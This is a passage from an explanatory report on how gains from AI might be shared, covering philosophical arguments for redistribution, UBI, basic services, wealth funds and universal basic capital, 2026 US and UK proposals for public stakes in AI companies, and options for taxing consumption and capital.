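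Compensation for risk would be distributed differently from compensation for lost earnings. Suppose AI added a 1-in-100,000 chance of death for each of 340 million Americans. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million. At that value, everyone would receive $137 for the risk, or about $47 billion in all. Compensation for lost earnings would go only to the people who lost them, such as translators.

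Paying for a risk also doesn't make it acceptable. People who die can't receive compensation, and nobody has asked the survivors for their consent. If the danger is large, this argument supports stopping the activity more than paying a dividend.

As for lost earnings, John Stuart Mill pointed out in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive exam gains from other people's disappointment, and that society gives the losers no right to compensation. A new restaurant doesn't owe money to the one across the street. But people accept such losses partly because competition benefits most of them over a lifetime, and because losers can try something else. These reasons weaken as AI takes over the other work people could turn to, and they would fail completely if AI could outcompete everyone at everything.

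Money may not replace everything people lose when they lose their jobs. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'* that people could find most of the benefits of work elsewhere, except contributing to society. Francesco Fuso Nerini of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute has proposed rewarding people for verified contributions such as restoring ecosystems or distributing food, funded partly by AI wealth. But volunteers already contribute without a wage, so the problem may be smaller than it sounds.

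### Protection from domination

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives at will, so even a slave with a kind master is unfree. If AI made a few owners rich enough to decide what governments do, everyone else, however comfortable, would depend on the owners' goodwill. So a free society has to stop wealth from concentrating that far.

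Critics can answer that Sanders's plan may still leave power concentrated, by moving it from a few owners to a few officials. The plan would give the public's voting shares to a seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate. Sanders would reply that voters can remove the politicians who appoint the commissioners. Spreading the shares among millions of people instead would avoid the need for a commission, but would leave nobody with much say over the companies.

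On this argument, inequality is bad because it puts some people in the power of others, even if it isn't bad in itself. Parfit would call this badness instrumental. If strict laws could keep money out of politics, the argument would give no reason to tax large fortunes. It would still support an income that nobody could withdraw on a whim, since people too poor to refuse an offer are easy to push around.

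### Nozick and the basketball player

The main argument against redistribution also comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*:

1. People are entitled to what they acquire without violating anyone's rights, and to what its rightful owner gives or sells them.
2. If everyone is entitled to what they hold, the distribution is just, however unequal it is.
3. So a government that takes some of it to create a better pattern violates the owners' rights.

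Nozick asked readers to start from whatever distribution they considered perfectly just. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The fans owned their money and spent it willingly, so it is hard to see what makes the result unjust. The argument applies well to an AI company. If 100 million people each agree to pay $20 a month for a chatbot, the company takes in $24 billion a year.

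Rawls replied that people earn their money under tax rules they already know, so Chamberlain was entitled only to what remained of the $250,000 after tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives Nozick a good reply, that a government trying to preserve a pattern must keep changing the rules as the economy changes, and so will keep breaking its word. This objection counts heavily against a one-off seizure of half a company's stock, since shareholders bought it with no such warning, but much less against a tax on future profits that a government announces in advance.

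The philosopher G. A. Cohen also objected that the million sales affect people who took no part in them, because Chamberlain's wealth gives him power over others. Similarly, a translator who loses a living to AI took no part in the 100 million subscriptions. Nozick would say that the translator never had a right to customers, which is a reasonable reply about lost income but a weaker one about power.

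Nozick's theory also leaves room for some transfers. It requires people to put right past injustices, so a company that built its model with stolen books would owe the writers compensation. Nozick also accepted a version of John Locke's proviso, under which property owners must compensate anyone their acquisitions leave worse off than if natural resources had stayed in common. He thought free markets easily passed this test. They might not if the owners of robots took up so much land and energy that people without capital couldn't feed themselves. But the baseline is extremely low, so losing a job to a machine would not alone entitle someone to compensation under the proviso.

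Nozick's theory is weakest in explaining how people first come to own things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, he never explained why acquiring an unowned thing in a particular way gives someone a right to it. That gap would matter a great deal if companies began claiming energy and materials in space.

### What founders and investors deserve

A simpler defence of owners is that people deserve the rewards of their effort, skill and risk-taking. Founders and investors backed AI when it might have failed, so they deserve its profits.

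It is hard to separate what AI developers deserve from what they gained by luck. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recall that Alexander Fleming owed the discovery of penicillin to a stray Petri dish. A developer's contribution also depends on timing. If a rival would have released an equally good model six months later, the first company has given the world six months of extra use. For a model worth $10 billion a year, that contribution is worth $5 billion, even if the company earns from the model for a decade.

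People can deserve rewards for success that involved luck. Every success involves some, and Fleming had the skill to understand what he was looking at. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that large contributors may deserve larger returns, and reject only a claim to the whole benefit. But there is little reason to think anyone deserves rent, such as the $9 in the AI supplier's fee in the translation example, which can't be justified by the costs the supplier's investors bore. There is even less reason to think an heir deserves it, since the heir did none of the work.

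### Having enough, and levelling down

Harry Frankfurt rejected equality as a goal in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). He argued that the moral aim should be for everyone to have enough, and that once they do, it doesn't matter morally if some have more. In one of his examples, ten people have 40 units of a resource between them and each needs five to survive. If they share equally, each gets four and all ten die, but eight could survive if they got five each.

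Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights has a similar limit. People have a claim to technology when they need it for health, food or education, and the claim ends once they have those things.

Deciding what counts as enough is difficult, especially when technology keeps changing what is possible. If AI produced a treatment that added 50 healthy years to life and only owners could afford it, everyone else would still live to 80, which seems enough today. Frankfurt's defenders can raise the threshold, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect the content of human rights to grow as technology improves. But a threshold that rises with whatever the rich can buy starts to look like a concern for equality. New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* points out that Frankfurt never denied that inequality can have bad effects, so he could also accept the argument about domination.

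The levelling-down objection is aimed at people who think inequality is bad in itself, whom Parfit calls telic egalitarians. Suppose a government destroyed every AI system, so that the owners lost a fortune and the workers gained nothing. A telic egalitarian would have to say the result was better in one respect, because it was more equal, and many people find that absurd.

Egalitarians have several replies. Most of them also value wellbeing, so they can call the outcome better in one respect but far worse overall. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that a change can be an improvement in some respect even if it benefits no one. For instance, we might think it better if wicked people did not end up happier than saints, even if nobody gained from the difference. Those whom Parfit calls deontic egalitarians object to how an inequality came about,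 so their objection doesn't commit them to any view about destroying machines.

Most redistribution isn't levelling down, because someone receives the money. In the table above, only the step from the large transfer to equal incomes makes both groups poorer.

### Does cheap AI already share the gain?

If sharing means everyone benefits, low prices and free chatbots may already be enough. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

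Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give an example of how well this can work. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the design for free. The belt has since saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States, without any transfer. But this depended on Volvo choosing to share the design. In the 1600s a family of London surgeons invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died whom the instrument could have saved.

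Low prices also benefit people as buyers, so they do little for someone who has lost an income. In the translation example, a translator who loses $45 on each contract would need to buy one and a half contracts, saving $30 on each, to break even. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that ordinary market access can be enough where price doesn't stop people from using a technology, but they doubt it will be for AI, partly because many places lack the infrastructure to run it. Cheap AI does make each dollar of a transfer buy more, so it can reduce the transfer people need but not replace it.

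### Minimum, compensation or equal shares

A government would pay different people depending on which of these arguments it accepted, and some of the arguments would no longer be convincing if AI left everyone better off than before.

| Argument | What it supports | If everyone gains from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing marginal utility | Transfers to poorer people until the costs outweigh the benefits | Still applies |
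| Difference principle | The highest income the worst-off group can have | Still applies |
| Luck egalitarianism | Equal shares, apart from differences people chose | Still applies |
| Common inheritance | Equal shares of the public's part | Still applies |
| Compensation for losses | Payments to those who lost | No longer applies |
| Compensation for risk | Equal payments for equal risks | Still applies |
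| Protection from domination | A secure minimum and limits on the largest fortunes | Still applies |
| Having enough | A minimum | Applies to anyone still below it |
| Nozick's entitlements | Repayment of theft and a very low minimum | Only the repayment is likely to apply |
| Desert | The most for those who contributed most | Still applies |

A minimum for everyone has the widest support, because most of these views imply it and few conflict with it outright. The argument for equal shares relies on a more contested premise, either that luck should not affect income or that the public already owns part of what AI produces.

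Whether everyone gains from AI also depends on the point of comparison. Workers who end up earning more than they do today may still have a claim to compensation if they would have earned even more without AI.

Arneson (2014) argues for accepting gains even when they are unequal. If a change would help one person and harm nobody, refusing it to keep everyone level is unfair to the person it would have helped. That is a good reason not to block AI just because owners would benefit more than workers, but it doesn't help us choose between ways of dividing the gain. In the example where AI triples output to 300, both groups gain whether workers end up with 90 or 180. Frankfurt would not object to 90 if workers could live well on it. Rawls would keep raising the workers' income until any further transfer left them with less.

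## Should people receive cash, services or ownership?

Cash is the simplest way to support people who lose their income to AI. Ownership is harder for a government to take away, so it matters more if people might lose their political influence along with their wages. But even the most ambitious American plan for public ownership would initially pay each person only about $1,000 a year.

### The four main schemes

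A UBI gives everyone cash, while universal basic services (UBS) give everyone free access to things like healthcare, housing and food. The state owns the investments in a sovereign wealth fund on the public's behalf, whereas universal basic capital (UBC) gives each person a stake to own directly.

| Scheme | Who owns the assets | What people receive | Closest working case |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Whoever owns them already | Regular cash | Temporary trials |
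| UBS | The state owns clinics, schools and so on; other assets don't change hands | Free services | Nordic welfare states |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Dividends or services | Alaska and Norway |
| UBC | Each citizen | Shares and the income from them | US accounts for children |

No country has a permanent UBI, as Growiec and colleagues point out, although Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton support one. Trammell and Ho suggest that a government might have to stop people from borrowing against their future payments, as American law does for Social Security. Otherwise someone could pledge 20 years of UBI to a lender and have nothing to live on.

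Norway and Sweden come closest to universal basic services (UBS), though they don't give everyone free food or housing. Services protect people from rising prices. If the cost of treating an illness doubles, a free clinic still treats the patient, while a fixed cash payment that used to cover the bill now covers only half of it. But with services the government decides what people need, so a family that owns its home gains nothing from free housing, though it could have used the cash.

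Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a Permanent Fund since 1976. The fund now holds $91 billion and helps pay for the state's budget, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). It also pays every Alaskan an annual dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

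Norway's fund is much bigger. According to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026), it manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year, nearly $12,000 per citizen, through the ordinary budget rather than by sending people cheques. The fund therefore pays for something close to universal basic services.

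The nearest thing to UBC is a US scheme for children. The government puts $1,000 into a "Trump account" for each child born between 2025 and 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michael Dell Gives $6.25 Billion to Trump Accounts for Kids* (2025). Michael and Susan Dell are adding $250 each for another 25 million children. By law the money can go only into funds that track the whole US stock market. Capital could also take other forms, such as the basic allowance of computing power that Huang and Manning suggest giving everyone.

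### A trial of $1,000 a month

The best American evidence on cash comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund. Its researchers recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020 they paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a control group.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, published by Eva Vivalt and colleagues in July 2024, found that people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. The share of them in the labour market was 2 percentage points lower, and their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. Their payments were $11,400 a year higher than the comparison group's, so they gave up roughly 13 cents of other income for each extra dollar. Their partners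 cut their hours by a similar amount.

Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients used the money to hold out for better jobs, and no clear increase in education except perhaps among the youngest.

The effects on wellbeing were disappointing. In a companion study, Sarah Miller and colleagues found large improvements in recipients' stress and ability to afford food, but these faded after the first year. Recipients used more medical care without becoming measurably healthier.

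The trial is good evidence that $1,000 a month doesn't make most people stop working, and Growiec and colleagues report that experiments elsewhere have generally found small effects on work. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a UBI in an economy that AI has transformed. Recipients knew the money would end after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs, and nobody in Texas or Illinois paid higher taxes to fund it. If AI did most of the work, a fall in working hours would also do little harm to the economy. It would then matter more whether people could live well on the money for decades, which no trial has tested.

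### How much control people would have

Trammell and Ho think the main difference between these schemes is how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. They order five possibilities, from least control to most:

1. Philanthropy, where the owners of the machines decide whether to give anything.
2. UBI, where citizens vote for politicians who can tax and regulate the owners.
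3. A sovereign wealth fund, where the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends, even from a company that moves abroad.
4. UBC, where citizens hold the votes and receive the dividends themselves.
5. UBC with "kill switches", where each citizen can also shut down some of the machines.

Services would probably sit near UBI on this scale, since they leave private companies in the same hands.

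Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the order isn't strict. A fund that owned 10% of a company could force a meeting with its directors, while 300 million people with tiny stakes might not bother to vote. Someone with non-voting shares would have an income from the company but no say in it.

A government could also pay a UBI and let people buy shares with it. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why that might not be enough. People used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. One person's decision to sell also affects everyone else, because a society where a few people own all the robots could be dangerous even for those who sold willingly. And a large fund may be able to invest in private companies that small savers can't.

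The second reason is the most important, because better financial advice wouldn't remove it. Suppose every family would rather have $5,000 now than a share that gives it a negligible amount of power. No single sale makes a noticeable difference, but if every family sells, together they lose all the power their shares gave them.

### Which scheme would reduce inequality most?

Growiec and colleagues rank UBC first because it is the only policy they studied that changes who owns capital. A UBI funded by a capital tax comes close behind. They expect a UBI funded by a tax on AI software to do the least in the long run, because they think software's share of income will shrink.

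They also claim that a UBI alone leaves inequality unchanged, since it adds the same amount to everyone's income. If two people have incomes of 20 and 180, a UBI does leave the gap between them at 160, but it reduces the ratio of their incomes, which starts at 9 to 1.

| Policy | Poorer person | Richer person | Gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 180 | 160 | 0.40 |
| UBI of 50 each, with no tax to fund it | 70 | 230 | 160 | 0.27 |
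| 50% flat tax, returned equally | 60 | 140 | 80 | 0.20 |

The first and second rows have the same gap and the same variance, a measure of spread based on the size of such gaps. But Growiec and colleagues say they measure each income relative to the average, and on that measure the variance falls by more than half. They concede in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would change "slightly", but here it falls by a third.

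Their broader point still holds, because a real government has to fund the payments. In the third row, the government uses a flat tax to collect 10 from the poorer person and 90 from the richer one, then pays 50 to each. The richer person funds the poorer person's entire net gain of 40, even though both face the same tax rate and receive the same payment.

If all income came from capital, UBC could produce the same incomes. If the government took half of each person's shares and divided them equally, the poorer person would keep shares paying 10 and gain shares paying 50, for a total of 60. The richer person would again have 140.

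The two policies diverge when the economy grows. If all capital became ten times as productive, UBC would automatically pay the two people 600 and 1,400. A UBI that stayed at 50 would leave them with 240 and 1,760, almost as unequal as with no UBI. To match UBC, the UBI would have to rise in line with capital income. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against that, since each percentage point cut from the annual increase saves them money.

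UBC can widen the income gap if people sell their shares. If the poorer person sells the new shares to the richer one and spends the money, their original incomes of 20 and 180 become 10 and 190, a wider gap than without the scheme. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people should not be able to sell their UBC holdings or accumulate more of them. Russia's experience supports the restriction on selling. In 1992 its government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply to investors who became very rich.

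A ban on selling also has a drawback, because a person with a sick child or a good idea for a business couldn't turn their shares into cash. A government could reduce this problem by paying a UBI as well.

Trump accounts break both rules. Owners can start to withdraw the money at around 18, and families can add up to $5,000 a year before then, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). If shares return 7% a year, a child with only the government's $1,000 will have about $3,400 at 18, while a child whose parents also add the maximum every year will have about $173,000. The accounts could therefore make wealth less equal, even though the government's grant is equal.

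### Which would last once workers can't strike?

Workers can now pressure employers and governments by refusing to work. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution because workers had this power. Factories needed literate workers, and literate people living close together in cities could organise. If robots did all the work, a strike would achieve nothing, and a government might stop serving people it no longer needed.

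Huang and Manning also warn of "no representation without taxation". They argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need the taxes citizens pay. If states got their revenue from AI companies instead and handed out benefits, citizens would become clients of the state.

Huang and Manning propose spreading ownership before that happens, an idea they borrow from John Rawls. Rawls favoured a "property-owning democracy", in which most people have capital and skills of their own, over a welfare state that tops up incomes but leaves wealth concentrated. Huang and Manning want governments to invest in AI training, electricity and internet access in poor regions, and shares for the public.

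Training is useful while people can still earn a living with AI, but under full automation it would no longer raise anyone's wages. The shares would still pay out. Huang and Manning accept that people might not work at all in that world, and say this makes it more important for them to own something.

Trammell and Ho suggest that the worry may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already makes large transfers to people whose work would earn little in the market, including the disabled, the destitute and above all the old. They also explain how such a system could continue without strikes. Each rich person pays tax because the others do. If one evades tax today, the others still fund the courts and inspectors that catch the evader, and that would catch anyone else who tried.

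This reply shows that states can support people they don't need for production, but retired people have advantages that others might lack. They worked and paid taxes for decades, they vote in large numbers, and almost every worker expects to retire one day. A family that owned robots would have much less reason to expect ever to depend on a UBI. But under full automation, people without wages would be a huge majority of voters, so they could protect their income as long as elections were free.

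Oil states are the closest thing to a test, since their governments can fund themselves from resources that need few workers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries dependent on oil tend to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and disputed that oil was the cause. Several Gulf monarchies support their citizens generously without letting them choose the government. Norway also provides generous support, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. So people may well keep their benefits after a state stops needing their work, but they are less certain to keep any power over the state.

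Each scheme would also fail in a different way. A government that wanted to cut a UBI could leave the payment unchanged while prices and other incomes rose. A wealth fund is harder to ignore, but politicians can still redirect the money. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half the dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that dividends have to compete with other spending in the annual budget. If Alaska paid residents 5% of its fund each year, each would get around $6,000, six times what they received in 2025.

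A government could cut UBC only by taking property from millions of named owners, which is hard to do quietly. Directly held shares are therefore probably the best protection against gradual neglect. They offer much less protection against a dictator, because a share is a legal claim that somebody has to enforce. Trammell and Ho's kill switches are meant for that situation. They would let people turn off machines, as workers can now withdraw their labour. But criminals or hostile states could use the same switches to stop a power station, and owners could build other machines without switches.

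### Proposals in the United States

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies, a plan he had defended as a return on a common inheritance. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Each would have to give the fund half of its shares within 90 days, and smaller companies would have to do the same once they grew large enough. Companies would also owe the fund half of any new shares they later issued, even those issued to pay staff, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

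Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest. That looks very difficult when the same data centres run both. The fund's seven commissioners would include experts on AI safety, privacy and public safety, and a workers' representative. No more than four could belong to the same party.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill, which did not yet have a number, unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

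President Trump also likes public stakes, though much smaller ones. In 2025 he ordered officials to draw up plans for a national wealth fund. His administration has since acquired holdings in Intel, US Steel and several mining and quantum-computing companies, as Zuckerman describes. Fortune puts the administration's equity strategy at $27 billion.

In June Trump told reporters that a stake in AI companies would be like "a partnership with the American public" and would "make 'em rich". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people involved were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the government had no legal mechanism for acquiring them.

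Some of the pressure came from the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his plan. In April OpenAI published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to The Next Web (2026), AI companies would donate shares to the fund and citizens would receive the benefits.

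By July OpenAI was considering a plan to give 5% of its shares, with other AI companies giving similar amounts. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said the shares might go into Trump accounts, which would bring the wealth fund closer to UBC. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware. In October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

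Anthropic has also raised the possibility of national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put more emphasis on taxes and giving in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He supported progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular, and said that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Such a pledge could do a lot of good, but it ranks lowest on Trammell and Ho's scale because the founders decide who benefits. Amodei has since written a second essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Cameron lists among the industry's own proposals.

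Senator Mark Kelly has suggested a fund that would provide something closer to services than to a dividend. Leading AI companies would pay into it, and the money would go to things like training workers and keeping energy affordable, according to his office.

### What the stakes would pay

The table compares these plans with the two existing funds, as if each paid out 5% of its value every year. It uses OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion and a US population of 340 million.

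| Fund | Value per person | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | $390,000 | $19,500 |
| Alaska's fund | $123,000 | $6,100 |
| Sanders's 50% stakes | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's bill | $2,060 | $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $125 | $6 |

Judging by the last row, Trump's promise of riches looks very optimistic. Even Sanders's fund would pay in a year about what OpenResearch's recipients got in a month. To pay every American $1,000 a month at the same payout rate, a fund would need about $82 trillion, nearly 12 times the value Sanders's Senate office gives for his. Today, these plans would supplement people's wages. They could replace wages only if AI companies became far more valuable, which is also when people would be most likely to need the money.

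Many AI companies don't pay dividends either, and OpenAI is still losing money. If none of them paid any, Sanders's fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year to make the payments. After ten years the public's 50% stake would fall to about 30%. The fund could still be worth more than at the start if share prices rose quickly, but the public would have given up much of the control that Sanders wants it to have.

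Cameron argues that AI companies are a poor fit for a wealth fund because Norway and Alaska had oil revenue to save before they set up their funds. Zuckerman reports a related warning from economists that the US government, which runs a deficit, would have to borrow to invest. The warning applies if the government buys shares, but not if it receives them as a gift or a tax.

Sanders's office says that if AI companies fell in value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares. But if their value halved, everyone's dividend would halve too, and people who relied on it would feel that as a loss.

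### Owning and regulating the same companies

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to regulate it less strictly. Suppose regulators are considering delaying a new model because it might be dangerous, and the delay would reduce the company's $850 billion value by 10%. The government would lose $4.25 billion if it held a 5% stake and $42.5 billion if it held 50%.

Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of the company's models. Washington had already delayed GPT-5.6 only days before news of the 5% offer, as Tom's Hardware noted. Zuckerman suspects AI companies may want public shareholders as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Altman says a public stake is the best way to share the gains, and he could sincerely believe that while also welcoming the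 protection.

Governments already have an interest in company profits because they tax them. The US corporate tax rate is 21%, so a 5% stake would add fairly little to that incentive. But the tax covers every company, so if OpenAI lost customers to Google, the government would collect less from OpenAI and more from Google. A stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to favour OpenAI.

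Taking an equal stake in every AI company would remove that favouritism but create a new problem. A price war between OpenAI and Google helps their customers but hurts anyone who owns half of both. Sanders's commissioners would have a duty to promote fair competition, public safety, workers' welfare and the environment as well as the fund's finances, and the bill's summary doesn't rank these duties. Sanders would answer that he wants the public's votes partly to slow AI down. A commission that took safety seriously might use them that way, but voters would then be asking it to cut their own dividend.

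Kimball (2026) makes a related objection in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, that a government with so much at stake would never let these companies fail. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing them out. But Congress could still rescue them with other money, and would face much more pressure to do so if every household received a dividend from them.

Norway largely avoids these conflicts by investing only abroad and spreading its money across thousands of companies, very few of which it regulates. Trump accounts reduce them because they invest in index funds that hold the whole stock market, and individuals own the accounts. Both approaches give up most of the influence over AI companies that Sanders wants. But a government that mainly wants to share the income has little reason to own large stakes in a few AI companies, and one that mainly wants to control them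 can pass laws instead.

### Polls on public ownership

About seven in ten Americans in a June survey agreed that the government should make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, according to Fortune. That is high support for a policy that Congress has barely considered. It might fall in a political campaign, because opponents would point out that many voters own some of that stock through their retirement accounts.

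Polling by King's College London in May found that 65% of people in Britain expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while only 7% thought that society would share them fairly. Byrne (2026) cites these figures in *A Piece of the Machine* and worries that people who expect to gain nothing will resist using AI at all, which would hold back productivity.

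### A fund for a country without AI giants

The Institute for the Future of Work points out that Sanders's plan wouldn't work in Britain, because the biggest AI companies aren't British and the government can't tax half of their shares.

Byrne, a Labour MP, proposes that Britain bargain with AI companies over things they need from it. His National AI Dividend Fund would take a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure or data helped a company make a profit. One of those things is electricity. Britain has about 500 data centres, and another 315 projects have applied to connect to the grid. Microsoft has faced connection dates as late as 2033, so it might be willing to give up some shares or revenue to be connected sooner.

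LabourList (2026), a news site about the Labour Party, published a similar proposal for a National Data Wealth Fund. The government would license public data to companies instead of selling it, and put the royalties or shares into a fund for the public. Huang and Manning describe a third option, in which British citizens would buy bonds that paid a fixed return and an "AI dividend". Bonds raise money without a tax, but people with no savings couldn't buy them.

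None of these is government policy. Britain does have a Sovereign AI Fund, which Byrne wants to expand, but it started with about $675 million, or roughly $10 for each person in the country. A larger fund would depend on how much companies were willing to pay for power, land and data. If Britain asked for too much, they could build their data centres elsewhere.

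## What should be taxed, and what would the tax cost?

Taxes on spending, land and excess profits could share some of the gains from AI without slowing growth much. Taxes on machines are riskier while people still need machines to do their jobs, because workers may bear part of the tax through lower wages. The case for taxing machines gets stronger if they end up making nearly everything and their owners reinvest most of the proceeds.

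*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from water fees for data centres to a wealth tax. Gordon and Elena Spatoulas Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that the debate has moved to choosing a tax before lawmakers have said what they want it to achieve. The aim matters because a tax meant to discourage automation raises less money the more it succeeds.

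### Why wages can't carry the load

About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what could replace it. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council, but the company had no input into the analysis.)

Governments rely on taxing wages because wages make up most of people's income. They also have a reason to tax the normal return to capital lightly. That return is the minimum that persuades people to invest, so taxing it discourages investment. But people work less as the tax on wages rises, so above some rate, raising the tax further brings in less money. The table shows that rate, calculated with Korinek and Lockwood's formula on the assumption that people work 0.5% less when they keep 1% less of each dollar they earn.

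| Labour share | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue at that rate (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American taxes at all levels of government come to about 25% of GDP. With a labour share of 30%, a government that taxed only wages would have to take more than four-fifths of them to raise that much. With a labour share of 10%, even a 100% tax on wages wouldn't raise enough.

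### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of tax revenue as wages shrink, as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. If a consumption tax adds 25% to every price, $100 buys goods priced at $80 before tax, whether the money came from wages, dividends or savings. This has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on the wealth people already have.

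The tax also doesn't reduce the reward for saving. If someone invests the $100 for a year and it grows to $110, it will buy $88 of goods, 10% more than the $80 it would have bought at the start. A 25% tax on investment income would cut that reward to 7.5%.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace every US tax. High rates encourage people to evade the tax or do things for themselves. A household might wash dishes by hand, for example, to avoid paying the tax on a dishwasher. Retired people who paid tax on their wages would also pay again when they spent their savings.

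Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so a consumption tax alone also takes a larger share of their income. Returning the money as equal payments reverses this. At a 25% rate, someone who buys $20,000 of goods pays $5,000 in tax and someone who buys $1 million pays $250,000, but both get the same payment back.

Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax with equal payments wouldn't discourage saving. But they object that a billionaire who reinvests everything pays no tax until they spend the money, and meanwhile owns a growing share of the economy. They also worry that if a government can't commit to a rate, the rich will delay spending until the rate falls.

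### Capital income and growth

A tax on capital income takes part of owners' profits, dividends and interest every year. Suppose machines return 20% a year and owners reinvest all of it. One unit of capital becomes about 38 units in twenty years. If the government takes a quarter of the return and people spend the revenue, capital grows by 15% a year and reaches only about 16 units in the same period.

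| Starting from 1 unit of capital | No tax for 20 years | 25% tax, revenue consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital after 20 years | 38.3 | 16.4 |
| Total consumed from the tax by then | 0 | 5.1 |
| Revenue from a 25% tax in year 21 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The loss comes from spending the revenue on consumption. If the government invested the money in the same machines, total capital would still reach 38, and the public would own 22 of it. This is one reason to pay the revenue into a wealth fund instead of sending it out as cash.

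The faster capital can grow, the more the tax reduces it. With a 5% return, the same tax would leave capital 21% smaller after twenty years, compared with 57% in the example. Trammell and Patel add that today's growth comes mainly from labour-saving technology, so lower saving doesn't permanently slow it. Under full automation, saving would determine how fast the economy grows.

Korinek and Lockwood show that, in an economy where people do most of the consuming, a government could replace a tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes, among other things, that everyone can borrow freely, that differences in earning ability never change, and that the consumption tax rate can go as high as necessary. If evasion limits that rate, some tax on capital income becomes worthwhile.

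Korinek and Lockwood reach a different answer for an economy in which AI systems own the capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. A consumption tax would then miss most of what the economy produced, so people would have to tax the capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat setting this tax like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. In the simplest version of their model, people should take about 4% of the capital each year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. If capital grows by 20% a year, that is about a fifth of the growth, close to the tax in the example.

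The best tax rate is sensitive to people's preferences. If extra consumption matters much less to people as they get richer, they have more reason to take some of the gains early, and the best rate in one of Korinek and Lockwood's examples rises to 11% of the capital, or more than 60% of the year's growth.

### Do workers end up paying?

Albrecht argues that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as their work matters. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 25% tax means machines must earn about 6.7% before tax. Savers invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn that, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower pay.

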